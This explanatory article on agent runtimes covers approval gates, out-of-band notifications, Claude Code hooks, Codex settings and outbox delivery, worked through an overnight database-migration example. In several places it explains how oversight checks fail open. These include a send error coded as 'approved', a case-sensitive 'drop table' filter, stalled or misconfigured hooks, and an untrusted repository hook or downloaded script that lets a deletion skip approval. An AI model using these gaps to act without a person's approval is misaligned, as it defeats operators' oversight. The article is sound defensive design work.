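# Out-of-band notifications for AI agents: approvals, incidents and run outcomes

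## What an agent notification is and what it does not decide

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools. For example, an agent moving customer records to a new database issues a command, reads the result and issues another, until it finishes or gives up. Each command is a tool call, which might run a program, query a database or send an email. The model only requests each call. Separate software, the runtime, calls the model, executes its tool calls and enforces permissions on them. A run is one execution of an agent on a task, from its start to its completion, failure or cancellation.

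A run can last for hours with nobody watching, but an operator is still responsible for it and can approve, refuse or stop its actions. Notifications are messages the runtime sends to tell the operator that something has happened or that the run needs something, so the operator doesn't have to keep watching. SynthOrg's *Notifications*, a preview build of one agent system's documentation, gives a typical list: approval gates, budget breaches, system errors and escalations after a timeout.

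A notification does not give an agent permission to act. The two are easy to confuse because the message on the phone often includes an Approve button, which makes the request, the answer and the authority to act look like one thing.

### One run and four events

Suppose an engineer at an online shop starts an agent run at 22:00 and goes to bed. The agent's task is to copy the customer records into a new database, delete the old one and write to customers about the new login page.

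At 01:12 the copy is complete, and the agent requests a call that deletes the old customer table. The shop requires a person's approval for deletions, so the runtime stops the call at an approval gate, which holds an action until a person's approval is on record. At 02:30 the agent schedules an email to all customers for 07:00. The shop lets emails go out unless someone objects, so 07:00 is the veto deadline. At 03:40 a script that the agent downloaded tries to connect to an unknown server, and the runtime blocks the connection. At 05:15 the machine runs out of memory and the runtime crashes.

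| Event | Stored state | Message | Operator's reply | Permission check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to delete the table | The exact call, marked as waiting for a person | "A deletion awaits your approval" | Approve or refuse | Before deleting, the runtime looks for a recorded approval |
| Email scheduled for 07:00 | Text, recipients and deadline | "This email goes out at 07:00 unless you object" | Object, or do nothing | At 07:00 the runtime looks for a recorded veto |
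| Connection to an unknown server | A log entry with the address and the script | "The runtime refused a connection" | Stop the run, or permit the address in future | Already over: the address is not on the permitted list |
| Crash | Whatever the runtime saved before 05:15 | "The run has failed", if another process is there to send it | Restart or abandon the run | None at the time; after a restart, the checks on the deletion and the email apply again |

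The stored state matters most when something breaks. AGNT5, a workflow software vendor, keeps the pause before an approval in the workflow's saved state rather than in process memory, so the process can restart while a person is still deciding. If the shop's runtime had held the deletion request only in memory, the request would have been lost at 05:15, and the engineer would have woken to a message about a call that no longer existed. But if the agent had already scheduled the email with an outside mail service, it would still go out at 07:00, nearly two hours after the run that wrote it had failed.

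After the engineer taps a button, the runtime has to receive the reply, verify it and store it. This creates the decision record, the stored approval, refusal or veto that the runtime consults before acting. Vercel tells developers to save the request, wait for the human decision, then save the verified decision. A system can also lack any way to receive the reply. Longshore, in *Human-in-the-Loop Is a Delivery Guarantee, Not a UI Feature*, describes one that signed approvals cryptographically and wrote them to a tamper-evident journal, but whose only connected source of replies was a test stub. A person could see the Allow and Deny buttons, but their click never reached the system. The record also has to be exact, because a bare "ok" at 01:30 would leave open which table the engineer meant. AGNT5 warns against free-form text as the only record, and its sample approval of a refund holds a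 status, the reviewer's identity, a reason and the approved amount.

A runtime that has crashed cannot report the crash, so another process has to detect that its heartbeat has stopped. A heartbeat is a regular signal whose absence shows that a system or channel has failed.

### The gate and the message about it

The gate holds the deletion call even without the message, and the engineer finds it waiting when she opens her laptop at eight. The shop has lost some hours, but the table still exists. If there were no gate, the runtime would delete the table at 01:12, and even a perfect message would only give her a prompt and accurate account of the loss.

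The gate exists because software alone cannot catch every such mistake. Müller (2026) describes an agent that deletes customer records after receiving an incorrect ID. The tool call is valid, and only someone who knows which customer was meant can see that the ID is wrong.

Claude Code, a runtime in which Claude models edit files and run commands, separates blocking an action from sending a notification about it. Users can attach hooks, which are their own scripts or other handlers that run at fixed points. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook that runs before a tool call can block the call by returning exit code 2 (an exit code is the number a program returns when it finishes). Claude Code ignores that code from a hook that runs when a notification is sent. By the time a notification hook runs for a permission prompt, the action is already on hold, because the hook starts only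 after the prompt has been waiting for about six seconds. In a terminal, each keystroke delays the hook further.

Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* includes a script for the shop's case. It searches each command for "drop table", the database instruction for deleting a table, and refuses the command if it finds those words. (A hook can also return "ask", which leaves the decision to a person.) The search is case-sensitive, and programmers commonly type that instruction in capitals, so if the shop copied the script unchanged, it would let those commands through, and no notification would fix that. Anthropic advises using the permission system for a hard allow or deny, because the filter that selects commands for a hook is only best-effort.

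### Terms for sending, waiting and failing

Out-of-band means sent by a different path from the one the agent is working through. At 01:12 nobody sees a prompt in the terminal window where the run is working, but a push message to the engineer's phone is out-of-band and might wake her. Bernstein's *Notifications* describes a runtime that separates the two paths. A person steers a run through chat connections, while news from unattended runs, such as "task failed" or "budget exceeded", goes out by a different path. The channel that carries a notification is called its transport. It can be phone push, chat, email, an open connection, or a webhook, which is a web request from one program to another.

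Best-effort delivery means that the runtime tries to send a notification, and may retry, but doesn't guarantee that it arrives. The engineer's phone may be switched off at every attempt, for example. Some failures also go unreported. The command that Anthropic suggests for Mac notifications fails silently if the application behind it lacks permission to show them. A runtime can at least keep a record of unsent messages by writing each one to a durable list, called an outbox, before trying to send it.

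With synchronous sending, the runtime sends the push message about the deletion and waits for the push service to respond before calling the model again. With asynchronous sending, it hands the message to a background process and goes straight on to the customer email. This saves time, but a Claude Code hook that runs in the background cannot stop the action that triggered it, because the action does not wait for the hook's result.

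"Synchronous" and "asynchronous" can describe human oversight as well as software. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) follows a taxonomy by Baum and Laux in which synchronous oversight means monitoring in real time with the power to intervene at once, and asynchronous oversight means reviewing logs or audits periodically. The paper's own study was of asynchronous oversight: eight university tutors reviewed the conversations of an AI learning assistant with 159 students over three months. Under this taxonomy, an engineer who reads the overnight log at eight in the morning is overseeing the run asynchronously, even if the runtime sent its messages promptly.

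A system fails closed when it holds an action back because a check or a reply is missing. For example, if no answer has come by eight, the table stays in place. It fails open when it lets the action proceed anyway, as when an email goes out because no one has objected by 07:00. One runtime can do both. In a Claude Code session that cannot show a permission prompt, a call that needs permission fails closed, since Anthropic specifies that it is denied unless a hook returns a decision. But a checking hook that crashes or times out fails open by default on most events. The tool call then continues through the normal permission flow, where other rules may still stop it. Setting `onFailure` to "block" makes the failed check itself stop the call.

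### Two meanings of "block"

Programmers often demand that a notification never block execution. The verb "block" makes this demand easy to misread as an argument against approval gates.

Blocking can mean holding an action for a decision, or stalling the whole run because a message could not be sent. The gate deliberately holds the deletion because the shop's rules require it. But suppose the runtime sends its push message at 01:12 synchronously, without a time limit, while the push service is down. The runtime then waits indefinitely, and the agent does not get to the customer email or the rest of the cleanup, although nobody decided to stop them. A time limit shortens such a stall but does not prevent it. In Claude Code, the default limit for a command or web-request hook before a tool call is 600 seconds, so a user who puts an alert into that hook may wait ten minutes for every call if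 the alert service hangs. The rule "must never block execution" is about this kind of stall. It applies to the message about the gate, and the gate can still hold the deletion for as long as necessary.

Vendors do not always use these terms consistently. AgentRQ's glossary entry *Notification* distinguishes a notification, after which the agent continues working, from an approval, for which it waits. Yet the entry also lists "decision requests" and "blocking alerts" as uses of notifications. It is simpler to treat the message about a held action as a notification like any other, while the gate holds the action. Bizbox's *Deep Dive* (2026) uses clearer terms, giving work that waits for a person the status "awaiting_human" and reserving "blocked" for work that waits on other work.

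Designs differ in how much of a run stops at an approval gate. Cantina, whose agents can ask to suspend a user's account, pauses the run until a person replies or a timeout fires. The shop's runtime sets the deletion aside and lets the agent carry on. Neither design needs to hold a connection open while it waits. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) describes agents that pause for approval without long-lived server connections, using the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Claude Code's "defer" option works similarly on a single machine. A hook returns "defer", the turn ends, and the pending call stays in the saved transcript. The program that started the run asks a person through its own interface and later resumes the session. The same call then triggers the same hook, which can now return "allow" or, if the person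 hasn't answered, "defer" again.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists approval workflows without timeouts or escalation paths among its anti-patterns, because execution stalls indefinitely when no reviewer is available. A timeout does not have to count as approval. On Cantina's platform, a timeout aborts the action or sends a message through a backup channel, but never runs the gated tool. A deferred call in Claude Code has no timeout and stays on disk until a routine cleanup deletes the session, by default after 30 days. Junction, which makes a control panel for coding agents, recommends a strict routine for approvals after hours and accepts that this will delay some work that could have continued.

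### What a lost message may change

If the message about the deletion goes missing, the shop loses time, but if the one about the email goes missing, the email is sent without the engineer having a chance to object. Designers of agent software disagree about how to handle this difference, and their answers fall into four positions.

- The message has no power over permission: the runtime acts on decision records alone, so a lost message can delay an action but can never authorise one.
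- Delivery belongs to the control: an approval step that cannot reach a person and bring the answer back is broken, as Longshore argues, however well the runtime guards its records.
- Silence counts as consent after a deadline: the operator gets a fair chance to object, and the action goes ahead if no veto is on record when the time is up.
- People should be asked much less: scrutiny declines as requests pile up (approval fatigue), and a gate that a person passes as a matter of routine, in the words of Faas and colleagues, "supplies no oversight at all".

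## Notifications as side effects with no power over permission

On the first view, a runtime deciding whether an action may go ahead uses three inputs: the operator's policy, the decision record and the time. The result of sending a message is not an input. As a function:

`permitted = f(policy, decision record, time)`

The shop's policy requires an approval for the deletion at 01:12, and none is on record, so the deletion is not permitted. It is still not permitted at 03:00 or 08:00, whether the push message reached the engineer's phone, failed or never left the machine. If she approves at 08:05, it becomes permitted. A push that wakes her might lead to an approval at 01:20, but the message can affect permission only if she then records an approval. Programmers call the message a side effect because the runtime sends it alongside its main work and never uses the delivery outcome in the permission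 check.

The same function decides whether the customer email may be sent. It returns no before 07:00, and from 07:00 it returns yes unless a veto is on record.

### Why the send result should not count

A runtime can break the rule by letting a failed send grant permission. The code that does this usually looks harmless:

```
try
    answer = ask_on_chat(call)
on connection error
    answer = "approved"      # so the run does not get stuck
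```

The programmer wrote this line to keep a long run from hanging. But when the chat service goes down, the line removes the approval gate from every run that uses it, and the operators don't find out because their alerts go through the same service. An agent tidying up firewall rules could cut off the chat service by accident, or a script it downloaded could do so on purpose, and the agent's next deletion would then go through without a person's approval.

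Treating a successful send as permission is also a mistake, because the send result is no evidence of what the operator wants. It is only weak evidence of what she knows. A success reply from a push service typically means that the service has accepted the message, but her phone may be switched off. A timeout is ambiguous too, because the message may have arrived even though the reply was lost.

The rule can also be broken in the opposite way, when a failed send stalls work that needs no approval. Suppose the runtime posts a progress message after each of fifty steps and waits for the chat service every time. If the service hangs and the time limit is ten seconds, the run loses about eight minutes. With Claude Code's default limit of ten minutes, it loses more than eight hours. If all of a company's agents post to the same service, one outage can stall them all at once, including those whose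 next step is to read a file.

The rule also makes permission easier to audit. The policy, the records and the clock time are all in storage that the runtime controls, so an investigator can use them to reconstruct why each action ran. If permission also depended on delivery, the investigator would need the push provider's logs too.

### Sending without blocking

To follow the rule, a runtime has to separate three jobs that are easy to write as one: saving the request, sending the message and checking permission.

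```
# Runtime: the agent requests a call that needs approval
begin transaction
    insert call  (id 41, exact command, status "waiting")
    insert event (id 9001, call 41, "approval needed", unsent)
commit
signal the worker             # returns at once

# Worker: a separate process
repeat
    event = oldest unsent event that is due
    try
        send(event, time limit 5 seconds)
        mark event as sent
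    on error
        log the error
        set a time for the next attempt

# Runtime: the permission check
function permitted(call, now)
    rule = policy for call
    if rule is "free"             return yes
    if rule is "needs approval"   return (decision is "approved")
    if rule is "veto until T"     return (now >= T and decision is not "vetoed")
    return no

# Operator's inbox
list all calls with status "waiting"
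```

**The runtime should commit the event in the same transaction as the state change.** A transaction is a group of database writes that either all take effect or all fail, so using one prevents two problems. If the runtime sent the message first and crashed before saving the call, the engineer would receive a request for a call that was never saved. If it saved the call and crashed before saving the event, nobody would get a message.

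**The runtime should hand the event to a separate worker.** It only signals the worker and doesn't wait for a response. If the signal gets lost, the worker finds the event the next time it checks the table. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles its telemetry (logs of what the agent did) similarly. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, the exporters collect events in batches, send them asynchronously and flush what remains at shutdown. A crash could therefore lose the last batch. That is tolerable for telemetry, but an approval request should be in the database before anything else happens.

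**The worker should send each notification with a short time limit, and log any errors without passing them on.** Five seconds is an arbitrary limit, but there must be one, and only the worker should wait for it. Retries from this outbox are a delivery issue, except that they affect permission in one way. A message that timed out may have arrived anyway, so the engineer will eventually receive the same request twice.

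When a chat service is down for hours, an agent that reports every step can fill the memory or disk of the machine it runs on. The runtime therefore needs a limit on the number of unsent events in the queue. Above that limit, it can merge or discard routine progress messages while counting how many it dropped. An approval request is stored as a row in the table of calls, so it remains even if the runtime drops the event announcing it. The runtime should also catch errors when it inserts routine messages into the queue. Otherwise, a full disk will stop an ungated call because a progress report could not be saved.

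**The inbox should read from stored state.** It then lists every waiting call, whether or not a message about it arrived. If every push fails overnight, call 41 still appears in the morning. An inbox built from delivered messages would be empty, and the engineer would have no sign that anything was missing.

A gated call still depends on the database. If the runtime can't read the decision record, it can't find an approval, and the deletion waits.

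### What a hook can do in Claude Code

According to Anthropic's hooks reference for Claude Code, a notification hook cannot affect what happens next. Claude Code ignores the hook's exit code and its `continue` field, which hooks on other events can use to stop the agent. It keeps only a terminal sequence, which can ring the bell or raise a desktop alert. Anthropic says these hooks are for side effects such as forwarding a message to an outside service. Hooks can also call a tool on another server. If that server is still connecting, Claude Code waits for it when the hook runs before a tool call, where the hook's answer could change the outcome, but not when the hook is responding to a notification.

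StopFailure hooks run when an API error, such as a rate limit or a failed login, ends the agent's turn. They have no decision control either, and Claude Code ignores their exit code and nearly all of their output. There is nothing left to permit by then, but an operator would still want an alert about the error.

Hooks that run before a tool call, on the PreToolUse event, have power over that call. But if a hook finishes successfully and prints nothing, the call continues through the normal permission flow. Anthropic states explicitly that a silent hook does not approve the call.

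A command hook that times out has the same result by default, and whether this is safe depends on the rest of the configuration. If a separate permission rule requires a prompt for database commands, the shop's engineer still gets a prompt. If the shop allowed all database commands and relied on one hook to catch deletions, nothing would protect the customer table when that hook stalled. Anthropic warns users not to rely on a stalled hook to block a command.

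Simpler mistakes can have the same effect. By Unix convention, a program returns exit code 1 when it fails, but Claude Code treats that code as a non-blocking error unless the hook also printed a valid decision. A policy script that relies on exit code 1 alone to refuse a call therefore doesn't block it. If the script's path is mistyped, the script never runs and the call continues. An HTTP hook, which posts the event to a web address, also lets the call continue when the connection fails or the server returns an error. A team that requests approvals through an HTTP hook connected to a chat service has therefore built the first breach, even if its code has no faults. During an outage, only the other permission rules can block the action.

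If `onFailure` is set to "block", Claude Code blocks the call when a command or HTTP hook fails. A hook fails if it cannot start, times out, returns invalid output or exits with any code other than 0 or 2, even if it printed an approval first. For an HTTP hook, a failed connection or an error status also counts as a failure.

| Hook | After a timeout, by default | After a timeout, with `onFailure: "block"` |
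|---|---|---|
| Notification, StopFailure | No effect on any action | No effect on any action |
| PreToolUse (before a tool call) | The call continues through the normal permission flow | Claude Code blocks the call |
| PreToolUse, asynchronous | Claude Code enforces no timeout, and the call has not waited | The setting has no effect |
| PermissionRequest (when a prompt is due) | The user decides; if no prompt is possible, Claude Code denies the call | Claude Code denies the request |
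| UserPromptSubmit (before the model receives a prompt) | The prompt reaches the model | Claude Code blocks the prompt |
| PreModelSwitch (before a change of model) | Claude Code blocks the switch | Claude Code blocks the switch |

The defaults differ between types of hook. A PreToolUse callback, a function that a developer registers through Anthropic's Agent SDK, blocks the tool call if it exceeds its time limit. Anthropic explains, for the equivalent callback for prompts, that it may be acting as a policy gate that must not fail open. A command hook may also be acting as a gate, but its author has to opt in to that protection.

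The permission rule concerns lost messages, and a crashed check is a different failure, so the rule does not determine which default is better. It does determine which hooks should use `onFailure: "block"`. On a hook that decides whether a command is allowed, the setting makes the check fail closed. On a hook that runs before each tool call only to post a message to chat, the setting creates the second breach, because a chat outage then blocks every call. Permission checks and notifications therefore need separate hooks.

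When one script both decides permission and runs a side effect, the order matters. Anthropic's example runs the policy check and prints its decision first, then uploads metrics in the background with the upload's output redirected. If the decision came from the background process, a denial could arrive after Claude Code had stopped reading, and the call would go ahead. The script also has to pass on the check's exit code. Otherwise it ends with the exit code of its last line, which is 0, and a check that exited with code 2 to refuse the call would not block it.

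Running an alert hook asynchronously keeps it from holding up the agent, but Claude Code does little else to get the alert delivered. It starts a separate process for each execution and enforces no timeout on hooks set to `async`, so processes pile up if the chat service hangs and the script has no time limit. In a non-interactive run, Claude Code also kills any asynchronous hook still running when the session closes, so a "run is complete" message could be lost. Anthropic advises starting a fully detached process for work that must outlive such a session. Hooks for the end of a session have a default limit of 1.5 seconds, which may be too short for a slow web service. Losing a message in any of these ways doesn't affect permission, but a team that needs its messages to arrive has to build its own worker to send them.

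### Codex's notify program and built-in alerts

Codex has two notification settings, which cover different events. `notify` names an external program, such as a script that posts to a chat webhook. Codex runs the program and passes it a description of the event, including the thread, the working directory and the agent's last message. `tui.notifications` controls the terminal interface's alerts, which appear as a desktop banner or a bell.

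OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists one event for `notify`, "currently only `agent-turn-complete`", which marks the end of the agent's turn. The built-in alerts can also cover `approval-requested`. The word "currently" suggests the event list may change, and OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes `notify` as a command invoked for notifications without listing its events. Both are reasons to test an installed version before relying on it. Users have reported the same limit, which Alford, in *My setup for Claude Code + Codex Notifications in iTerm2 and VS Code*, calls the key thing to know about the two mechanisms. Vaughan (2026) also listed only this event in June.

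Suppose the shop ran its migration in Codex and the engineer connected `notify` to her phone. She would get a push when a turn ended, but not when Codex stopped to ask about the deletion. The approval request would only ring a bell on a computer that nobody was near. Codex would still wait for her approval before the deletion, so the migration would stall overnight. *The Codex CLI Notification Pipeline* (Vaughan, 2026) includes a sample configuration that splits the events this way, sending completed turns to an external script and approval requests to the terminal. That suits someone working in another window. For an overnight run, the Codex hook event PermissionRequest, listed in the *Configuration Reference*, looks like the better place for a push script. Alford already uses Claude Code's event of the same name for approval alerts.

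In Claude Code, a PermissionRequest hook can allow or deny a request on the user's behalf, so a hook meant only to send a message should print no decision.

Codex also keeps its notification settings separate from permission. The `approval_policy` key controls when Codex pauses for approval, and removing the `notify` line does not change it. An operator can have Codex automatically reject some categories of request, such as requests for extra permissions, and these then fail closed without anyone receiving a message. In OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample configuration file, `notify` is off until the user sets it, the built-in alerts are on by default, and the approval policy has a separate entry.

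A notifier does have one kind of power, because it is a program that runs on the operator's machine. Codex ignores `notify` in a project's own configuration file, so a downloaded repository cannot set the command. Claude Code runs command hooks with the user's full permissions. In non-interactive mode, it treats the folder as trusted and runs hooks committed in the repository, even if the user has never accepted that folder. A hook's own commands are not tool calls and do not pass through the gate, so a notification script from a stranger's repository could delete the customer table without approval. An operator should review such a script like any other code that runs under her account.

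### What should happen when sending fails

For the shop, the deletion is the gated action. Copying a further table, which needs nobody's approval, can stand for the ungated ones.

| Failure | Gated: delete the old table | Ungated: copy another table |
|---|---|---|
| Push service down | The runtime keeps holding the call, and the inbox lists it | The copy runs at its usual speed |
| Slow webhook | The runtime keeps holding the call while the worker gives up and tries again later | The copy runs at its usual speed, because only the worker waits |
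| Worker crash | The runtime keeps holding the call; a restarted worker finds the unsent event | The copy runs, and the engineer hears about it late |
| Duplicate message | Two taps on Approve produce one decision and one deletion | The copy runs once; the second message changes nothing |
| Full queue | The runtime keeps the stored request, even if it drops the message | The copy runs; the runtime merges or drops progress messages and counts them |

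The duplicate message needs an extra safeguard. Each approval has to name the exact call, and the runtime has to change the call's status from "waiting" to "running" in a single database step that can succeed only once. Without that step, two taps a moment apart could start the deletion twice. A second deletion would probably just fail, but a second refund would pay the customer twice.

The scheduled email is the hard case for this position. In any of the first three failures, or with a full queue, the engineer may hear nothing before 07:00. With no veto on record, the email goes out. The runtime has followed the rule, since the policy permits the email at that time and a lost notification doesn't change that. A defender of the rule can reply that the policy is at fault, and that a shop that can't accept an email nobody had a chance to stop should require a recorded approval. That reply is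 consistent, but the defender has to concede that where silence counts as consent, the rule protects the runtime's logic while the operator's chance to object depends on whether the notification happens to arrive in time.

### Tests that would expose a breach

Fault injection means breaking a component on purpose and observing the rest of the system. The tests below cover only permission and speed. A runtime could pass them all even if its notifier never delivered a message, so delivery needs separate tests.

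1. **Success against failure.** Replay a fixed list of tool calls, because a live model may choose different ones each time. Run the list once with a sender that always succeeds and once with a sender that always raises an error, keeping the policy, decision records and simulated clock the same. The same calls should run both times. If the deletion runs only when sending fails, an outage grants permission.
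2. **A server that never answers.** Point the webhook at a server that accepts connections and then stays silent. Measure the time between ungated calls and compare it with a normal run. Merely switching the server off is a weaker test, because a refused connection returns an error at once and a missing time limit goes unnoticed.
3. **Approval during an outage.** With the push service down, approve the deletion from the inbox. The call should run. If it doesn't, the runtime is probably waiting for the message to count as sent before it accepts a decision, which makes delivery an input in the other direction.
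4. **A crash between sending and recording.** Kill the worker after the push service has accepted the message and before the worker has marked it as sent. After a restart, the engineer should receive the message again. Tap Approve on both copies at the same moment and count the deletions.
5. **A flood.** Set the queue limit to ten, generate a thousand progress events with the sender switched off, and then request the deletion. Memory use should level off, the ungated calls should all finish, and the inbox should list the deletion.
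6. **Unreadable records.** Cut the runtime off from its database just before a gated call. It should hold the call. A runtime that treats a database error as "no objection found" would send the customer email whatever the engineer had decided.
7. **A missing policy script.** Anthropic describes this test for Claude Code: register a checking hook with `onFailure` set to "block", leave the script file missing and ask for a harmless command such as `ls`, which lists files. Claude Code should refuse it. Without the setting, the same missing script is a non-blocking error and the command runs. Repeating the test with a script that sleeps past its time limit covers the stalled check, and repeating it with the alert hook instead shows whether someone has given that hook the power to block by mistake.

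## Delivery as part of the approval control

A runtime whose notifier never delivers anything can still protect the shop's customer table by holding the deletion forever. Some designers don't consider that human oversight, because the shop required approval so that a person could judge the deletion, and she can't judge a request she has never seen. On this view, an approval control includes getting the request to a person and getting her answer back, and both need guarantees.

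Heed's *Why Slack and Email Are Not a Human-in-the-Loop Strategy for AI Agents* (2026) argues against sending approval requests through ordinary chat. The request may be buried under unread messages, the approver may be away with no named substitute, or the service may report the message as sent although nobody can later prove who saw it. Heed sells desktop alerts that record an acknowledgement, so it benefits if readers distrust Slack. Such failures do occur, though, and not only with AI. Atlassian's *Approval Notification Not Sent for Pending Service Requests in JSM DC* describes a service-desk fault in which a request reaches its approval stage but the approver gets no message.

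Heed also warns that an agent may go ahead unsupervised after a missed notification. That can only happen if the system allows the action when the approval request times out. Otherwise the action waits, possibly for a long time if nobody is looking. Akka, which sells software for running agents, warns that pending items without deadlines become a backlog nobody is responsible for.

### Recording a message before sending it

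The system whose Allow button had no effect belonged to one of two projects that Longshore repaired in June 2026. The other had the opposite fault, in that its agent's Slack replies were lost without a trace if the process died just before sending them. Longshore built a receiver for approvals in the first project and an outbox for replies in the second. Both record the obligation before sending, attach an idempotency key (an identifier that lets software recognise a second copy of the same message), redeliver from a poller (a background task that checks at intervals for unfinished work), and deny when no decision arrives.

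His outbox carries an agent's replies, but it could also carry approval requests. Suppose the shop's runtime used it to request approval for the deletion at 01:12. The runtime first writes the request to disk as pending, with a random identifier as its key. It then posts the request to Slack with the key in the post's metadata, which readers don't see. Slack returns a timestamp that identifies the post, and the runtime stores the timestamp and marks the request as delivered.

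Suppose the runtime crashes after writing to disk but before posting. The record on disk survives the crash, which a retry loop inside the sending code would not. When the runtime restarts, it finds the message still pending in the outbox. It searches the Slack thread for the key, finds nothing and posts the request. The engineer receives the request late by however long the restart took.

An acknowledgement is lost when Slack posts the request but the connection drops before the timestamp comes back. The runtime returns "queued" to the agent so that it doesn't call the tool again and create a second message with a new key. The poller runs every 15 seconds by default. On its next pass, it finds the key in the thread and stores the timestamp of the existing post, so the engineer sees only one request.

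Longshore's code marks a message as dead when sending it fails with a permanent error. If that message is an approval request, the system should try another channel, because otherwise nobody will see the request.

Searching the thread goes beyond the usual outbox. Richardson accepts in *Pattern* that an outbox will sometimes send a message twice. The standard remedy, also given in AWS's *Transactional outbox pattern*, is for the receiving program to record which messages it has processed. A person reading messages on a phone doesn't keep such a record, so Longshore has the sender look for the earlier copy.

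This only works if the transport lets the sender check whether a message was sent. OpenClaw, a runtime whose agents people reach through chat apps, supports many channels and has to account for those without such a check. According to OpenClaw's *Message lifecycle refactor*, a channel that can check classifies an interrupted send as sent, not sent or unresolved, and the runtime repeats the message only if it was not sent. Other channels mark the message `unknown_after_send` and may send it again only where duplicates are an acceptable and documented consequence.

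Even on Slack, Longshore's search depends on terms that Slack sets. Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) limits new apps sold outside its Marketplace to one of the calls the search uses per minute, with at most 15 messages returned. Apps that a company builds for itself keep a limit of at least 50 calls a minute and up to 1,000 messages per call. A vendor who sold Longshore's design outside the Marketplace would soon exceed the limit with a 15-second poller. His published search also reads only one batch of results, so it could miss the key in a long thread and cause a duplicate post. A duplicate approval request does little harm, so the runtime can post again if the search fails, provided that two clicks still produce only one decision.

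Longshore reports 1,133 tests for the Slack project and full line coverage of its delivery module, which is evidence that the code does what he designed it to do. He does not report how many requests reached people before or after the change.

### The way back from the click

Only an authorised person should be able to produce a decision record. AWS's *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions* is a teaching sample that leaves out most of the necessary protection. It emails the approver two links, Approve and Reject. Each link contains the token that identifies the paused step, and neither requires a login, so anyone who receives a forwarded copy can approve. The sample records the approval under the email address given at setup, regardless of who clicked.

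The click on an approval link might even come from a program. Levine, in an Internet Engineering Task Force document on unsubscribe links, notes that anti-spam software often fetches the links in an email's header without any action by the user, and that the sender can't tell these fetches from a person's clicks. Mailing lists therefore added a page where the reader confirms. Similarly, a scanner that fetched links in the body of the shop's email could approve the deletion without any action by the engineer. An approval link should therefore only open a page where the engineer signs in, reads the request and presses a button. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a similar design, in which the reviewer works through an approval application that holds the credentials.

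Longshore's receiver uses a nonce, a single-use value that is attached to each prompt and expires after five minutes. When a click arrives, the receiver first confirms receipt to Slack, because Slack drops slow receivers, and then looks up the nonce. If the nonce has already been used, the receiver reports a replay and does nothing further. If the nonce is unknown, the receiver rejects the click. It also reads the Slack user's identity and bot status. The runtime still has to check that the user may approve deletions.

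UpSquad's *HLD* (2026), a draft high-level design whose listed author is a "Principal Technical Architect Agent", signs approval links with a signature computed from the request, the decision, the deadline and the operator's identity. The signature prevents anyone from turning a Reject link into an Approve link. It doesn't show who opened the link, so anyone who receives a forwarded email could use it unless the page also requires a login.

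Even an approval that names the exact call can cover a different action. At 01:12 the engineer might read a harmless command that runs `cleanup.sql`, and by 08:05 the agent might have rewritten that file. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes two protections against this. The runtime stores the exact command and working directory with the request and rejects the run if either changes. For scripts, it also tries to tie the approval to one file and denies the run if that file has changed. If it can't identify exactly one file, it refuses to create an approved run. OpenClaw calls this file check best-effort because a script can load other files that the check doesn't cover.

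The return path can also fail when a reply arrives too early. Microsoft lists a known issue in its approval workflows that arises when a person answers before the workflow reaches its waiting step. Longshore's receiver would likewise reject a click on a nonce it had not yet registered. If the runtime saves the request before it sends the prompt, and saves each reply on arrival, it can handle an early reply like any other.

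Two people may also answer differently. In UpSquad's design, the first decision wins, and the runtime reports a later, opposite one as a conflict without changing the outcome. If a colleague approves the deletion at 08:05 and the engineer refuses it a second later, the deletion goes ahead. This rule is simple to build, but the runtime could instead let a refusal override an approval until the command starts, since deleting the table a day late does the shop much less harm than deleting it against the engineer's objection.

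### Waiting longer than a process lives

Longshore's receiver keeps pending approvals in memory. A clean shutdown denies them all, and after a crash the receiver no longer recognises the old prompts, so nothing runs without approval in either case. The design suits an operator at her desk, but with a five-minute limit, the shop's request from 01:12 would expire at 01:17 however reliably Slack delivered the message. Automatic denials also appear in the journal under the same type as a person's refusal, so an auditor has to read the stated reason to learn that nobody answered.

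UpSquad planned to replace a similar wait, in which its software held a tool call open for up to five minutes and repeatedly checked for an answer. A restart ended the wait, and the product requirements called for approvals that could take 24 or 72 hours. Under the new design, the runtime pauses before the gated call, saves a checkpoint of the session and frees the process that was running it. The checkpoint holds what the runtime needs to continue later, such as the conversation so far. When an approval arrives, the runtime loads the checkpoint, possibly in a different process, and makes the same call. The runtime keeps deadlines in a fast in-memory store and rebuilds them from a copy in the database after a restart, which could otherwise leave a request waiting with no deadline.

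Once the state is on disk, waiting costs little. Serverless Land's *AWS Lambda durable functions Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflow* describes a sample that incurs no computing charges while it waits and rejects the request after 24 hours. Akka makes the same point about its own product. It also argues against ending the first run and starting a second after approval, because the second run has to reconstruct the first one's context. Resuming a saved run, however, risks repeating completed work. For example, approving a deletion in the morning could resend a customer email from the night before. Connic, another vendor, specifies that resuming does not repeat completed tool calls.

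Waiting for a reviewer can also end the run. On AWS's AgentCore service, code that waits for a reviewer can keep the runtime from answering health checks, and AWS ends the session if they go unanswered for 15 minutes. AWS tells developers to move the wait to a separate thread.

An approval request can go out of date while it waits, even if the agent's state is saved. By eight in the morning, the shop may have written new orders to the old database, and deleting it would destroy them. Elastic's *From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages* treats the deadline as part of the approval for this reason. Its example caps the whole workflow at 30 minutes so that nobody approves a repair on old evidence. Elastic sells the workflow software it describes. In that software, a step that waits for a person has no time limit by default, and Elastic advises users to confirm how the timeout behaves on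 their own version. Because the engineer is asleep, the shop would do better with a long wait and a fresh check just before the deletion than with a short deadline.

### Reminders, escalation and timeouts

A reminder goes to the same person as the first message but needs a new idempotency key, because a sender that searched for the old key would find the first message and not send the reminder. Both messages must refer to the same stored request, so that answering either one settles both.

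Escalation sends the request to someone else. UpSquad sets out a schedule for four kinds of approval:

| Kind of approval | Deadline | Escalation | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `dev_only` | 24 hours | None | Deny |
| `dev_review` | 24 hours | Once, 4 hours before the deadline | Deny |
| `full_pipeline` | 48 hours | Up the hierarchy, 8 hours before the deadline | Deny |
| `critical_path` | 72 hours | Up the hierarchy, 24 hours before the deadline | Deny |

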